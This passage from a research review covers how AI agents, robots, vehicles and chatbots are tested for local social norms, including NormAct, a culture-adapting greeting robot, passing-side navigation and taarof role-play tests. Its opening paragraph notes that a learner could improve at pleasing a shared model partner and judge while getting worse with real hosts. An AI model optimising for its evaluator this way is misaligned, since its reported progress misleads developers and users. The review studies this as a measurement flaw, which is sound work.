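The same model, Gemma4-31B, played the conversation partner and judged the learner. The judge kept no information from the partner role, but both roles relied on the same training. If that training gave Gemma a mistaken idea of how Japanese people expect a guest to behave, the partner would reward the mistake and the judge would confirm it. The learner would then get better at satisfying Gemma while its standing with Japanese hosts stayed the same or got worse.

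Human checks cover part of this risk. Two people reviewed 60 of Gemma's judgements and accepted 91.67 per cent, compared with 73.3 per cent for another candidate, Qwen3-32B. Evaluators from the cultures concerned reviewed 100 of the scenarios, which another model had written, and found 96 per cent plausible and 90 per cent free of stereotyping. In 8.3 per cent of a sample of successful conversations, the partner revealed the norm, so the learner did not have to infer it. In these checks, no one from the host culture talked to the learner and said whether it had caused offence.

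### Failing to use norms the model already knows

An agent can also break a norm it has already learned. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 550 simulated scenes involving familiar norms, such as waiting in a queue, turning off a tap and staying out of private rooms. The model receives a first-person view of each scene and an everyday goal, then plans a series of actions. The instructions don't mention the norm, and the model can reach the goal with or without breaking it.

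Plans from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro reached the goal in 67.4 per cent of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7 per cent. Naming a broad category, such as traffic rules, raised compliance to 43.9 per cent, and stating the specific rule raised it to 63.8 per cent. Without a reminder, no plan followed the norms of returning shared objects or washing used dishes.

Further tests with Gemini 3 Pro suggest that the models failed more because they overlooked relevant parts of the scene than because they didn't know the norms. Giving it five general norms from a large database raised compliance only from 21.6 to 24.5 per cent. Describing the relevant objects and their positions, without stating any norm, raised it to 67.1 per cent. NormGym and NormAct therefore test different abilities. A model that can learn an invented queuing rule by trial and error may still walk past the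 end of an ordinary queue, because nothing in its instructions indicated that the people standing there mattered.

Zhao and colleagues chose the norms in NormAct themselves and don't present them as universal. A high score would show that a model applies familiar norms unprompted, but not that it could adapt to a population that queues differently.

### Learning without giving offence

When an agent learns from its own breaches, its hosts bear the consequences. In a corridor the consequence is a moment's delay, but a hospital robot that learns where it may not go by entering a patient's room has already disturbed the patient. The agent can avoid this by watching first. Under NormGym's payoffs, an agent loses 0.1 points for each step and 20 for each breach, so observing for ten more steps is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a breach by more than 5 percentage points.

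The tested models learned least from watching. A developer could partly make up for this with ordinary software that counts, for each rule the model proposes, how often someone broke it and how often anyone objected. These counts would have exposed GPT-5.6 Sol's false belief within a few steps. They would not help with rules that nobody breaks, and they depend on recognising disapproval correctly.

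Asking is often the better choice. GPT-5.6 Sol's improvement from 44.0 to 90.7 per cent shows how much a correct answer can help. A question about the current situation, such as whether visitors may use this door, is also easier to answer than a request for a full list of conventions. The agent still has to realise there is something to ask about. The NormAct results suggest even a standing reminder to consider queues, privacy and shared property before acting would help.

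Harsher penalties are a poor substitute. Li and colleagues trained a conventional reinforcement-learning agent for a million steps on each norm. In the café, the agent reached all its goals when it was not penalised for breaches and collisions. Adding the penalties cut its score for reaching goals to 10.7 per cent and barely changed joint success, which rose from 6.7 to 8.0 per cent. The penalised agent spent more than half its steps waiting, and in about a fifth of the test episodes it only waited.

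## Testing robots and vehicles with the people who will meet them

The newcomers in NormGym received only a penalty and had to work out what they had done wrong. A humanoid robot that started with Japanese greetings got more guidance in Germany, where the people it greeted rated each greeting and, if it was wrong, named a better one. In *A Novel Greeting Selection System for a Culture-Adaptive Humanoid Robot*, Trovato, Zecca and colleagues (2015) compare the robot to a foreigner who greets people wrongly at first and learns the local rules after a limited number of meetings.

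### A robot that brought Japanese greetings to Germany

The robot, ARMAR-IIIb, could bow, nod, shake hands, raise a hand or hug. It chose a gesture from a table of situations, which differed by the person's gender and rank, how well the two knew each other, and whether they were meeting in public or at work. The table gave every gesture a weight in each situation, and the robot made the gesture with the largest weight. It chose its words from a similar table that included the time of day. The team took the starting weights from published research on Japanese greetings.

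Eighteen Germans took part, some more than once, for a total of 30 encounters. Each participant walked round a curtain, greeted the robot from about two metres away, and then rated its greeting on a five-point scale. Anyone who gave a 3 or less also named a better greeting and, if there was one, a situation that would have suited the robot's choice. These answers changed the weights before the next encounter.

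Suppose the weights for some situation are 0.5 for a bow and 0.3 for a handshake, and each correction changes a weight by 40 per cent. If a participant gives the bow the lowest rating and suggests a handshake, the bow's weight falls to 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 and the handshake's rises to 0.3 × 1.4 = 0.42. The robot will offer a handshake the next time this situation comes up. In the experiment, the corrections became smaller as training went on, and training ended when the robot's choices had almost stopped changing.

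By then the robot shook hands often and bowed in far fewer situations. It had also begun to hug, because some participants suggested it. The main change in its speech was that it dropped a workplace greeting, a literal German translation of *otsukaresama desu*. Japanese colleagues greet each other with this phrase, which thanks people for their effort, but Germans don't use the translation as a greeting.

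Trovato and colleagues checked the gestures against a reference table built from research on German greetings, measuring distance as the sum of the squared differences between the weights. The robot's final table was 0.324 from the German reference and 0.636 from its Japanese starting point, so it ended up nearer to German habits than to its own earlier ones. The paper doesn't give the distance between the Japanese starting table and the German reference, so readers can't tell from these figures what share of the way the robot moved.

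Thirty encounters are also few for a table that covers 36 situations. The team ruled out the six that pair a workplace with a stranger, and 30 encounters could at best cover each of the others once. For situations missing from its data, the robot estimated the weights by treating gender, rank, familiarity and place as separate influences.

The robot could not yet have learned this way by itself in an office lobby, because an operator typed in the situation and triggered each greeting, and all the feedback came from questionnaires. *A novel culture-dependent gesture selection system for a humanoid robot*, a shorter account of the experiment by Trovato, Do and colleagues, adds that the Germans kept to their own way of greeting whatever the robot did, answering a bow with a nod or a raised hand. They were therefore showing the robot local greetings, but it had no means of detecting them. The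 team suggests using cameras to recognise people's greetings and reactions, but expects this to be less accurate than asking people.

The experiment measured the robot's choices, not how much the Germans benefited from them. For evidence of a benefit, Trovato and colleagues rely on their earlier study in Egypt and Japan, in which people preferred the robot closer to their own culture. Those robots spoke either Arabic or Japanese, so participants may have preferred one partly because they could understand it.

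### Training a robot to keep left or right

A developer can build the local convention for which side to pass on into a robot before it arrives. In *Socially Aware Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Everett and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots to reach their destinations quickly without colliding, and added a small penalty for being in the wrong place relative to someone else. For example, a robot that should pass on the right loses points when an oncoming person is one to four metres ahead and up to two metres to its right. Mirroring the penalty zones produces a robot that passes on the left. The developer only has to define a breach, which is much easier than describing a good pass.

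The penalties also cover crossing paths and overtaking. Under the right-handed rules, robots pass oncoming people on the right and overtake on the left. The team trained three policies, one without a penalty and one for each set of rules, in groups of up to four robots. They tested each policy with two robots and with four. The table shows the share of manoeuvres that followed the right-handed rules in 200 random test cases, and the average time lost compared with going straight to the destination at full speed.

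| Robots in the test, penalty in training | Passing | Crossing | Overtaking | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two robots, no penalty | 90% | 68% | 37% | 0.27 s |
| Two robots, left-handed penalty | 2% | 15% | 14% | 0.30 s |
| Two robots, right-handed penalty | 98% | 85% | 83% | 0.31 s |
| Four robots, no penalty | 67% | 67% | 38% | 0.44 s |
| Four robots, left-handed penalty | 17% | 33% | 27% | 0.49 s |
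| Four robots, right-handed penalty | 88% | 71% | 70% | 0.46 s |

Without a penalty for breaking the rules, the robots developed their own mixture of them, usually passing on the right and also overtaking on the right. With the penalty, they followed either set of rules about equally well and lost only a few hundredths of a second more. They broke the rules more often in groups of four. Chen and colleagues explain that following the rules often means taking a longer path, and the size of the penalty determines how much extra distance a robot will travel to do so. Robots can be switched to the other side quickly, since training one of these policies took about nine hours.

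The team then put the right-handed policy on a real vehicle and sent it on ten trips among ordinary pedestrians on a North American campus. It moved at walking pace, and about ten people a minute came within two metres of it. A safety driver walking behind never had to step in. The team did not run the left-handed policy in the same place or measure how much the vehicle delayed anyone. The trips show that the vehicle could move safely through a crowd, but not that passing on the local side made a difference.

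In *Look Further*, Shiba, Obata and colleagues (2026) describe a delivery robot they built for the hallways of apartment buildings in Japan. When it detects someone eight metres ahead, it moves from the middle of the hallway to the left, the customary side in Japan. In a study with 42 participants, the team compared it with three versions that reacted only at close range, by swerving, slowing down or stopping. In a straight hallway, participants rated the early-moving robot significantly better for safety, smoothness and politeness. At blind corners, where nobody can see eight metres ahead, no version did significantly better than the others.

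Much of the advantage in the hallway could come from moving early. The robot travels at 0.4 metres per second and can move sideways at 0.2. If a person approaches at 1.2 metres per second, the gap closes at 1.6, so a robot that reacts at eight metres has five seconds and can shift by a metre. One that reacts at 1.2 metres has three-quarters of a second and can shift by 15 centimetres. The team would have needed to test a version that started moving right at eight metres to find out whether the side it moved to also mattered.

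Their pilot study of ten people suggests that the movement also works as a signal. Some participants felt anxious about a robot that kept to one side throughout, because they couldn't tell whether it would suddenly change position. They preferred to see it move aside. When it did so six metres away, they found the move uncomfortably late. At ten metres, some found it confusing, presumably because they didn't realise the robot was moving for them.

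### Passing strangers in the United States and Israel

People can stand in for robots in such tests because they can follow a script. Xiao, Mead and Mirsky (2023) used this approach in *Bi-cultural Investigation of Collisions in Social Navigation*. They sent local walkers towards pedestrians in a busy campus hallway in the United States and on a busy sidewalk in Israel. The walkers stepped to the left or right about a metre before meeting the other person. They looked either in the direction they were about to move or in the opposite one. The researchers counted a conflict when the two people bumped into each other, brushed past each other or had to swerve abruptly.

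The 145 American encounters ended in conflict 46 per cent of the time when the walker stepped left and 31 per cent when the walker stepped right. That fits a convention of passing on the right, although chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in 13. In the 100 Israeli encounters, people bumped into each other 35 per cent of the time when the walker stepped left and 40 per cent when the walker stepped right, so the walker gained nothing by stepping right.

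The milder conflicts in Israel are harder to interpret because the published percentages don't agree. The breakdown by where the walker looked implies that 49 of the 100 encounters passed without conflict, while the breakdown by the side the walker took implies about 17. Both give 38 bumps, compared with about three in the American data. The paper attributes the difference to a culture less averse to contact, but a hallway and a sidewalk can also differ in width and crowding.

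When walkers looked in a misleading direction, conflicts rose from 25 to 48 per cent of encounters in the United States, and bumps rose from 23 to 54 per cent of encounters in Israel. A robot that clearly shows where it is about to go may therefore help people in both countries, even if its developer has chosen the wrong passing side. However, the experiment did not include robots, and people may not read a robot's head or lights as they read a face.

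### How close to stand and how to speak

A robot that joins a conversation has to choose how far to stand from people. Eresha, Häring and colleagues (2013), in *Investigating the Influence of Culture on Proxemic Behaviors for Humanoid Robots*, asked 12 Arab and 12 German participants to position themselves and two 56-centimetre-tall Nao robots for a conversation. The Arab participants stood 66 centimetres from the robots on average, and the German participants stood 86. The two groups did not differ in how far apart they placed the robots.

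The distances in the two groups overlapped a good deal. The standard deviations were 20 centimetres for the Arab group and 26 for the German one. If the distances follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Arab participant would stand farther away than a randomly chosen German about 27 per cent of the time. A robot that set its distance by nationality alone would often choose the wrong distance.

Eresha and colleagues then had the robots walk up to mostly the same participants, stopping at 65 centimetres in one condition and 85 in the other. Each participant experienced both distances. Half of each group preferred the nearer distance and half the farther, so the result did not support a cultural preference. But half of the participants had not noticed any difference. The robots spoke gibberish so that the content of their speech would not affect the ratings, and two Germans thought the robots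 were planning an attack. Sometimes the face detection failed and the robots looked away, which people found rude.

Among those who had noticed the difference, five of six Arab participants preferred the nearer distance, while four of seven Germans preferred the farther one and one was undecided. These numbers are too small to support a conclusion. Attitudes towards robots were a better predictor. In both groups, people who preferred the nearer distance had been less anxious about robots beforehand.

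Politeness raises similar questions. Eresha and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot gave advice to Chinese and German participants. The Chinese participants found the robot more likable and trustworthy when its recommendations were implicit, while the Germans were less likely to accept implicit recommendations. *Paving the Way for Culturally Competent Robots* (2018) describes a similar pattern in the United States and China, where participants trusted a robot assistant more, and worked with it more effectively, when it followed their own culture's norms.

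These experiments let people react to a robot's behaviour, whereas surveys ask for opinions. In *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space* (2026), German respondents reported more trust in robots and more experience with them. Japanese respondents reported more fear, disgust and perceived threat, but also more enjoyment. A developer could use such answers to decide how carefully to introduce a robot, but not where it should stand or on which side it should pass. Someone who dislikes robots in general may still find one version much easier to walk past than another.

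### Care robots in England and Japan

Most of these encounters lasted a few minutes at most. In *The CARESSES Randomised Controlled Trial*, Papadopoulos, Castro and colleagues (2021) tested a robot for longer with older people in care homes in England and Japan. CARESSES was a project to develop culturally competent robots, which adapt what they say and do to a person's cultural background. The researchers randomly assigned residents to three groups. Two groups spent up to 18 hours over two weeks with Pepper, a humanoid robot, and the third received only their usual care. One Pepper group had the fully culturally competent software, and the other, a control group, had a different version.

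This design can separate the effect of having a robot from the effect of adapting it. If residents with either version do better than those with usual care, they may simply enjoy the company. Only a difference between the two Pepper groups would point to an effect of the cultural adaptation. Loneliness improved slightly in both groups compared with usual care, but not significantly, and physical health did not change significantly. The researchers conclude that the trial "cautiously supports" the value of culturally competent robots for psychological wellbeing.

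Their caution seems right, partly because the groups were small. One of the significant comparisons had a p-value of 0.031 and an effect size (partial eta squared) of 0.146. If it compared two groups, these figures imply a little over 30 people in total. With so few residents, the trial could easily miss a moderate difference between the two versions of the software. Wellbeing is also an indirect test of conventions, because a robot can greet a resident correctly every morning without measurably changing how lonely that person feels.

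### Driving software in a new country

When driving software moves to another country, its developers have to change both the legal rules it follows and the customs it expects. They can take the legal rules, such as the driving side or whether cars may turn right at a red light, from official texts and test them one at a time. They have to learn the customs by observing drivers, who settle by habit how small a gap to accept, whether to creep forward at a junction to claim a turn, and what another driver's flashing headlights mean.

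The Highway Code tells British drivers to flash their headlights only to make others aware of their presence, but many drivers flash to let someone else go first. A self-driving car that takes every flash as a warning will wait for a driver who is waiting for it, but if it takes every flash as an invitation, it may pull out in front of a driver who doesn't intend to stop. Even if developers comply fully with the written rule, they still have to find out what local drivers mean by a flash.

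Yielding raises the same problem, since most of the turning drivers observed in London did not give way to waiting pedestrians, even though the Code requires it. A self-driving car should follow the rule, but assuming that other drivers will is dangerous. Pedestrians who are used to being ignored may also hesitate when the car stops for them, so it needs a way to end the standoff that they will understand.

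Wrongly predicting that a pedestrian will wait can be much more dangerous than wrongly predicting that one will cross. In the simulator study described earlier, participants in Japan waited for larger gaps between cars than participants in Germany did. Software trained only on the Japanese participants would predict that some German pedestrians will wait when they are about to cross, and might brake too late. Software trained only on the German participants would slow down in Japan for people who were not going to cross, which wastes time but is less likely to hurt anyone. A test in the host country should therefore report the two kinds of error separately.

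Random driving is an inefficient way to find such errors. If a local custom matters at one junction in 200, a test drive through 1,000 junctions will include only about five relevant cases. Testers can do better by first letting local people drive while the software runs without controlling the car. They save each scene in which the software would have acted differently from the driver. Some of these differences will come from the driver's bad habits, so a local reviewer has to decide which behaviors the car should adopt, which it should only expect from others, and which are illegal.

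In the simulations described earlier, half an hour of recorded driving was enough. That figure is a poor guide to how much data a company needs for a new country, because the researchers did not transfer a policy from one country to another.

Testers also need to know how local pedestrians interpret the car. They can show pedestrians videos of the car approaching, slowing down or creeping forward, pause each video before the outcome is clear, and ask viewers whether they would step into the road. Showing the same videos in the source country reveals whether a movement that means "go ahead" in one place means "I'm going first" in the other. Since people may be bolder in front of a screen, testers should repeat the most important scenes with a real car on a closed road.

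To blame an accident in a new city on a mismatch in conventions, investigators would need to show that the car perceived the scene correctly, that local road users reasonably expected it to act differently, and that the same action would have worked in the source population. Without that evidence, the cause may have been a sensor that missed someone, an incorrect map, or another driver's mistake that would have caused the same accident anywhere.

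### Measuring the burden on people

A robot can arrive on time by making everyone else wait, so its travel time is a poor measure of how well it fits in. Cai, Yamasaki and Xiao (2026), in *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation*, argue that measures of success should also include whether people feel comfortable and safe, can tell what the robot intends, and accept it. A large simulation shows that the choice of measure can affect a comparison between populations.

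*PopNavShift* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of steering a robot through corridors, crossings and bottlenecks. A reactive robot adjusts its path only when a collision seems close. An early-yielding robot pulls aside and waits. A reciprocal robot assumes that it and the pedestrian will each do part of the avoiding. The team ran all three in the same 312 scenes with eight simulated populations, which differed in traits such as caution, mobility and time pressure.

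To measure how much the robot delayed a pedestrian, the researchers ran each scene again without the robot and subtracted the pedestrian's walking time in that run from the time with the robot present. They also calculated the average delay for the worst-affected tenth of pedestrians.

| | Reactive | Early-yielding | Reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot reached its destination | 90.3% | 81.5% | 87.8% |
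| Robot's travel time | 22.9 s | 28.4 s | 24.2 s |
| Average pedestrian delay | 1.25 s | 1.06 s | 0.65 s |
| Delay for the worst-affected tenth | 5.13 s | 4.42 s | 2.80 s |

The reactive robot ranks best by its own travel time but worst by pedestrian delay. The rankings also depended on the population. When Tan and colleagues switched from one population to another, two robots swapped places in 8.7 per cent of comparisons by travel time, but in 25.8 per cent of comparisons by average pedestrian delay. A team that recorded only travel times would therefore have missed most of these reversals. In one comparison, the researchers gave the simulated people a deadline and changed nothing else about them. The people then lost less time to the reactive and reciprocal robots, but more to the early-yielding one.

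The size of these effects is uncertain. A language model created the populations by answering questions on behalf of 600 invented people, and Tan and colleagues stress that these populations do not represent real cultures. With a different model of how pedestrians move, reversals in average delay rose from 10.5 to 35.2 per cent of comparisons on the scenes common to both movement models. Under both, however, the ranking by pedestrian delay was much less stable than the ranking by travel time.

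### A field trial

The weaknesses of these studies suggest how to design a better one. Suppose a company wants to move a delivery robot from a building where people keep right to one where they keep left. It should prepare two versions that look identical, travel at the same speed and move aside at the same distance, and that differ only in the side they take. Otherwise, as with the robot in *Look Further*, nobody will be able to separate the effect of the convention from that of better engineering.

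The company should also run both versions in the old building. If the keep-left robot causes fewer problems than the other version in the new building but more in the old one, the local convention is the likely reason. If it causes fewer problems in both, it is probably the better robot, perhaps because it has a clearer view on that side. To measure delay, the company should compare these results with periods when each building has no robot, as in the simulations by Tan and colleagues.

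The participants should be the people who use the building, at the hours when the robot will work there. Switching versions at random each hour prevents either from getting all the busy periods. Some trips should go through narrow passages, because in the simulations the average delay varied between populations by 2.23 seconds in corridors 1.8 metres wide, but by only 0.50 seconds in corridors 4.2 metres wide. Robots that failed to finish account for part of that difference.

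People who analyse the video should not know which version they are watching. For each encounter they can record:

- whether the person stopped, slowed down noticeably or changed sides more than once;
- whether the robot and the person blocked each other, and for how long;
- whether they touched, and how close they came;
- how long the person took compared with similar walks when no robot was there;
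- any sign of annoyance or disapproval, as judged by someone from the host population.

Results should include figures for the worst-affected tenth of people alongside the averages, because a few people may bear most of the burden. After the encounter, participants can fill in a short questionnaire about whether the robot seemed safe and polite and whether its intentions were clear. They should also describe what the robot did, since half of the participants in the approach-distance experiment did not notice the difference they were meant to judge. A small pilot can reveal distractions, such as gibberish speech, before they affect the main trial.

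The number of encounters depends on the size of the difference that matters. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap as large as the American one between stepping left and stepping right, a trial needs about 180 encounters with each version. The US study had 72 and 73. Repeated encounters with the same person add less information than encounters with new people, because individuals have consistent habits. If each person meets the robot ten times and those encounters have a correlation of 0.3, the total has to grow by a factor of

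1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3 = 3.7,

which means about 670 encounters, or 67 people, for each version. Having every person meet both versions would reduce that number, since their habits would then affect both results.

Repeated encounters are still worth testing because people's first reactions may not last. People may give an unfamiliar robot more room than it needs, or step in front of it to see what it does. They may also learn its habits, as Overcooked players did when they kept clear of a partner that always took the same route. The trial should run for several weeks, with separate results for each week and no changes to the software. If the robot were learning too, a fall in delays could come from changes in its behavior or in people's.

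If the untuned robot causes twice as many delays as the tuned one in the first week but the same number in the fourth, regular users of the building have learned to work around it. Visitors who meet it only once have no chance to learn this, so the trial should report their encounters separately. Those encounters should count for more in a hospital or railway station than in an office where the same people pass every day.

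## Testing politeness and turn-taking in language and voice agents

Tests of language and voice agents need people from the host population, who can tell when something sounds rude. Anyone watching a video can see that a robot is blocking a corridor, but a reply that is too direct or comes half a second too early is harder to notice, especially for developers who would have spoken the same way.

### Where a language model gets its manners

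A language model is first trained to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of documents, which doesn't yet give it a consistent way of addressing people. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model at this stage, completing a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The output names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona, as a web page might.

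Further training shapes how the model talks to people. Usually, people compare pairs of answers and pick the one they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then shifts the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. A newer method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

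Conventions can enter at both stages. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that systems trained mostly on English text tend to default to the directness common among English speakers. The people who compare answers add their own tastes. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) had two versions of Meta's Llama continue medical abstracts, one from before training on such comparisons and one from after it. The earlier version used "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words, and the later one used it 51.4 times. They then asked 400 people, nine in ten of them from Africa, to choose between abstracts that differed mainly in how many such overused words they contained. After careless participants were excluded, the rest preferred the version with more of these words in 52.4 per cent of 4,039 choices.

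Even a preference this slight can have a large effect. In the standard model of paired choices, a 52.4 per cent preference corresponds to a reward difference of ln(0.524 ÷ 0.476) = 0.096. Suppose training maximises the reward minus β times the distance from the original model. At the optimum, the odds of the preferred version grow by a factor of e^(0.096/β). With β at 0.05, that factor is about 7, so a model that originally produced both versions equally often would produce the preferred one about seven times as often as the other. Juzek and Ward studied vocabulary, but training could amplify a slight preference for cheerful thanks or brisk answers in the same way.

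According to *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), OpenAI picked raters for GPT-3 who often agreed with one another. This makes the training data more consistent, but it can also screen out people whose manners differ from the majority's.

### Taarof: offers that people expect you to refuse

In Iran, a taxi driver may tell a passenger at the end of a ride, "Be my guest this time." A visitor might thank him and get out, but an Iranian passenger would recognise the offer as taarof, a system of ritual politeness, and insist on paying. *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) used 450 role-play scenarios, including this one, to test whether language models respond appropriately.

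In one scenario, a boss getting up for coffee offers an employee some, and the employee should decline at first. In another, an employee brings a traditional tea from their own culture to a meeting, and a chief executive who declines it may cause offence, so refusing every offer would not work. About 70 per cent of the scenarios call for taarof, and in the rest it would be out of place. Five native Persian speakers reviewed all the scenarios.

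The models replied to a single remark in each scenario. GPT-4 judged whether each reply met a written expectation drawn from research on Iranian etiquette, and its judgements matched human ones on 47 of 50 sampled replies. The team also gave 30 of the scenarios to 33 people, 11 from each group in the table. The heritage speakers among them grew up with Persian as a family language.

| Respondents | Taarof expected | Taarof out of place |
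|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| Five language models | 34–42% | 76–93% |

The models did about as well as people with no Iranian background. Their overall scores of 52 to 56 per cent are misleading because a model that always answers directly will pass most of the scenarios in the right-hand column. Native speakers also missed nearly a fifth of the expected responses, so the answer key describes a common pattern that Iranians don't always follow.

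Writing the scenarios in Persian raised scores considerably. On those that called for taarof, DeepSeek V3 rose from 36.6 to 68.6 per cent, and GPT-4o gained 33.1 points. These models had apparently learned something about taarof but seldom used it in English, even when the scenario was explicitly set in Iran. An Iranian who writes to such a model in English would therefore get replies that mostly follow English speakers' conventions.

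Dorna, a version of Llama 3 with extra training on Persian text, did no better at taarof than the original model. Dorna scored 40.7 per cent in English and 11.0 points higher in Persian, while the original scored 41.7 per cent in English and 12.8 points higher in Persian. One likely reason the extra training didn't help is that ordinary text seldom explains which offers the speaker means literally.

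Training on taarof itself worked much better. Gohari Sadr and colleagues set aside 105 scenarios for testing and trained Llama 3 on the rest, using either DPO or supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce good replies.

| Llama 3 | Taarof expected | Taarof out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.2% | 63.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 59.0% | 77.8% |
| DPO | 79.5% | 70.4% |

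Putting twelve examples in the prompt, without any training, raised the first score to 57.6 per cent, almost as much as supervised fine-tuning did. DPO brought it close to the level of native speakers. Judging by the percentages, taarof was out of place in only 27 test scenarios, so DPO's improvement on those amounts to two scenarios. That is too few to rule out that the model now overuses taarof.

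GPT-4 also wrote some of the training replies and judged the results, so part of the improvement may reflect GPT-4's version of taarof. Each test ended after one reply, so it could not show whether the employee who declines the coffee would accept a later offer, and a model that always refused could score perfectly. The models tested are also old now, and newer ones may do better.

### Polite by one standard and rude by another

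The team ran Llama 3's replies through Polite Guard, a program that classifies text by politeness. It rated 84.5 per cent of them polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7 per cent met Iranian expectations in the scenarios that called for taarof. In one scenario, an opponent praises a footballer for scoring the winning goal. Before training, Llama 3 thanked the opponent and said it was thrilled. Most English speakers would find that gracious, but in Iran the footballer should play down the achievement. After training, the model credited its teammates and the opposing side.

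The opposite misunderstanding also occurs. In one scenario, a host urges chocolate on a guest who has declined it several times and says, "I won't take no for an answer." The guest is expected to accept out of respect. A non-Iranian participant replied, "Excuse me? I said no!" By that person's standards, the host had ignored a clear refusal. A general politeness score can't determine who is right because it applies one group's standard to everyone.

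A reply can also be acceptable for a bad reason. In matched scenarios where the same etiquette applied to both sexes, GPT-4o met expectations 43.6 per cent of the time when the user was a woman and 30.9 per cent when the user was a man. Some of its replies relied on stereotypes, such as insisting on paying because men should cover the meal. Testers who only count correct replies would miss these stereotypes.

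### Finding breaches in open conversation

Role-play tests an agent on situations that someone has already thought of. When real users ask for advice, drafts or opinions, a norm may matter even if nobody mentions it. *Cultural Compass* (Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for testing agents in such conversations. The method separates norms that apply among people from norms that people apply to an AI.

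In Egypt, it is a norm for guests to leave a little food on the plate at a host's home. A chatbot can break this norm only indirectly, for example by advising a visitor to finish everything. The Canadian norm against asking uninvited questions about someone's wealth can also apply to the chatbot's own conduct.

The method has four steps:

1. For each norm, generate 40 prompts that vary in what the user wants, how the norm comes into play and whether the prompt names the country. Some prompts have nothing to do with the norm and serve as controls.
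2. Collect the model's replies.
3. Have a language model pick out the norms that are relevant to each prompt.
4. Have a second language-model judge decide whether the reply breaks any of them. For norms among people, a reply counts as a breach only if it encourages or justifies one.

Cheng and colleagues tried this on three models, using an existing collection of etiquette from many countries. The table shows the share of replies that breached that etiquette.

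| Model | Among people: country unnamed / named | Applied to the AI: country unnamed / named |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 22% / 16% | 23% / 22% |
| GPT-4o | 15% / 15% | 11% / 12% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4% / 7% | 5% / 6% |

Naming the country helped only Gemini, and only with norms among people. All three models had fewer breaches for Western countries such as Sweden and New Zealand than for China or South Korea.

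These figures are provisional, since no human experts checked the judges. If the model in step 3 overlooks a norm, step 4 can't find the breach. The right-hand column has a further weakness because the etiquette collection mainly describes how people treat one another. A language model decided which of those norms an AI should also follow, without input from people in the countries concerned.

### Do people want an AI to have manners?

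People often apply social rules to computers even when they know no person is there. Researchers have studied this since the 1990s. In *Polite But Boring?* (2026), most participants disliked a chatbot that gave blunt feedback. They called it bossy or condescending, and several wanted to do the opposite of what it suggested. Most felt that a polite version did not judge or pressure them, though few were excited by it.

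Users are seldom polite to an AI. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) classified 250,000 conversations and found users blunt in 81.5 per cent, polite in 5.6 per cent and rude in 0.9 per cent, where "blunt" means making bare requests with no softening words. People relax their own etiquette with an AI, but someone who types "shorter" may still resent an equally curt answer. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) addresses users' preferences more directly. It analysed descriptions of how an AI should behave, written by 1,500 people from 75 countries. Truthfulness, requested by 49 per cent, was the only value that more than a quarter of them asked for. Some wanted the AI to seem human and others firmly did not.

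Culture seems to explain part of the disagreement. In *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (2024), Chinese participants cared more than European Americans about feeling connected to an AI and less about controlling it. African Americans fell between the two groups on connection but resembled European Americans on control.

Courtesy may also work differently when it comes from a machine. Mitiaeva and Xiao (2026), in *Talking Past the Machine*, compared 15,881 conversations with ChatGPT and 10,784 between people. Hedges, thanks and other softening words were associated with greater similarity between consecutive messages when people used them with each other, but with less similarity when ChatGPT used them. However, the people were chatting as equals, while ChatGPT's users were mostly asking for things, which could explain some of the reversal. Mitiaeva and Xiao also cite earlier work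 in which people trusted polite systems more.

The evidence against a bossy AI is therefore stronger than the evidence for one that observes every ritual. The taarof study can't show whether an AI assistant should practice taarof itself, because its models played human roles such as employees and friends. An assistant that drafts a reply to an Iranian host needs to know taarof, but developers should ask Iranian users whether it should also modestly deflect their compliments.

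### When has the speaker finished?

A voice agent also has to decide when to speak. The simplest system waits for a fixed period of silence, usually about a second. But Inoue, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Turn-taking Prediction Using Voice Activity Projection*, point out that people's pauses within a turn are typically longer than the gaps between turns. In the English telephone calls they used for testing, the same person went on speaking after 90 per cent of the silences. An agent that starts speaking whenever there is a silence will therefore often interrupt, but waiting long enough to be sure the person has finished will make it seem slow.

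The following made-up example shows how one threshold can cause both problems. Callers in group A pause for 0.3 seconds on average in mid-turn, and callers in group B for 0.6. Both pause three times per turn. If pause lengths follow an exponential distribution, a common model for waiting times, the chance that a pause outlasts a threshold of *T* seconds is e^(−*T*/*m*), where *m* is the group's average pause. The chance of at least one interruption per turn is then

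1 − (1 − e^(−*T*/*m*))³.

| Threshold | Group A's turns interrupted | Group B's turns interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 47% | 82% |
| 1 second | 10% | 47% |
| 2 seconds | 0.4% | 10% |

Suppose also that people in group A usually answer each other after 0.2 seconds. With a threshold of one second, the agent interrupts nearly half of group B's turns, yet makes group A wait five times as long as they would for a person's reply. Doubling the threshold prevents most of the interruptions but makes group A wait ten times as long. Separate thresholds would help only if the agent could identify each caller's group.

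### Training on one language and testing on another

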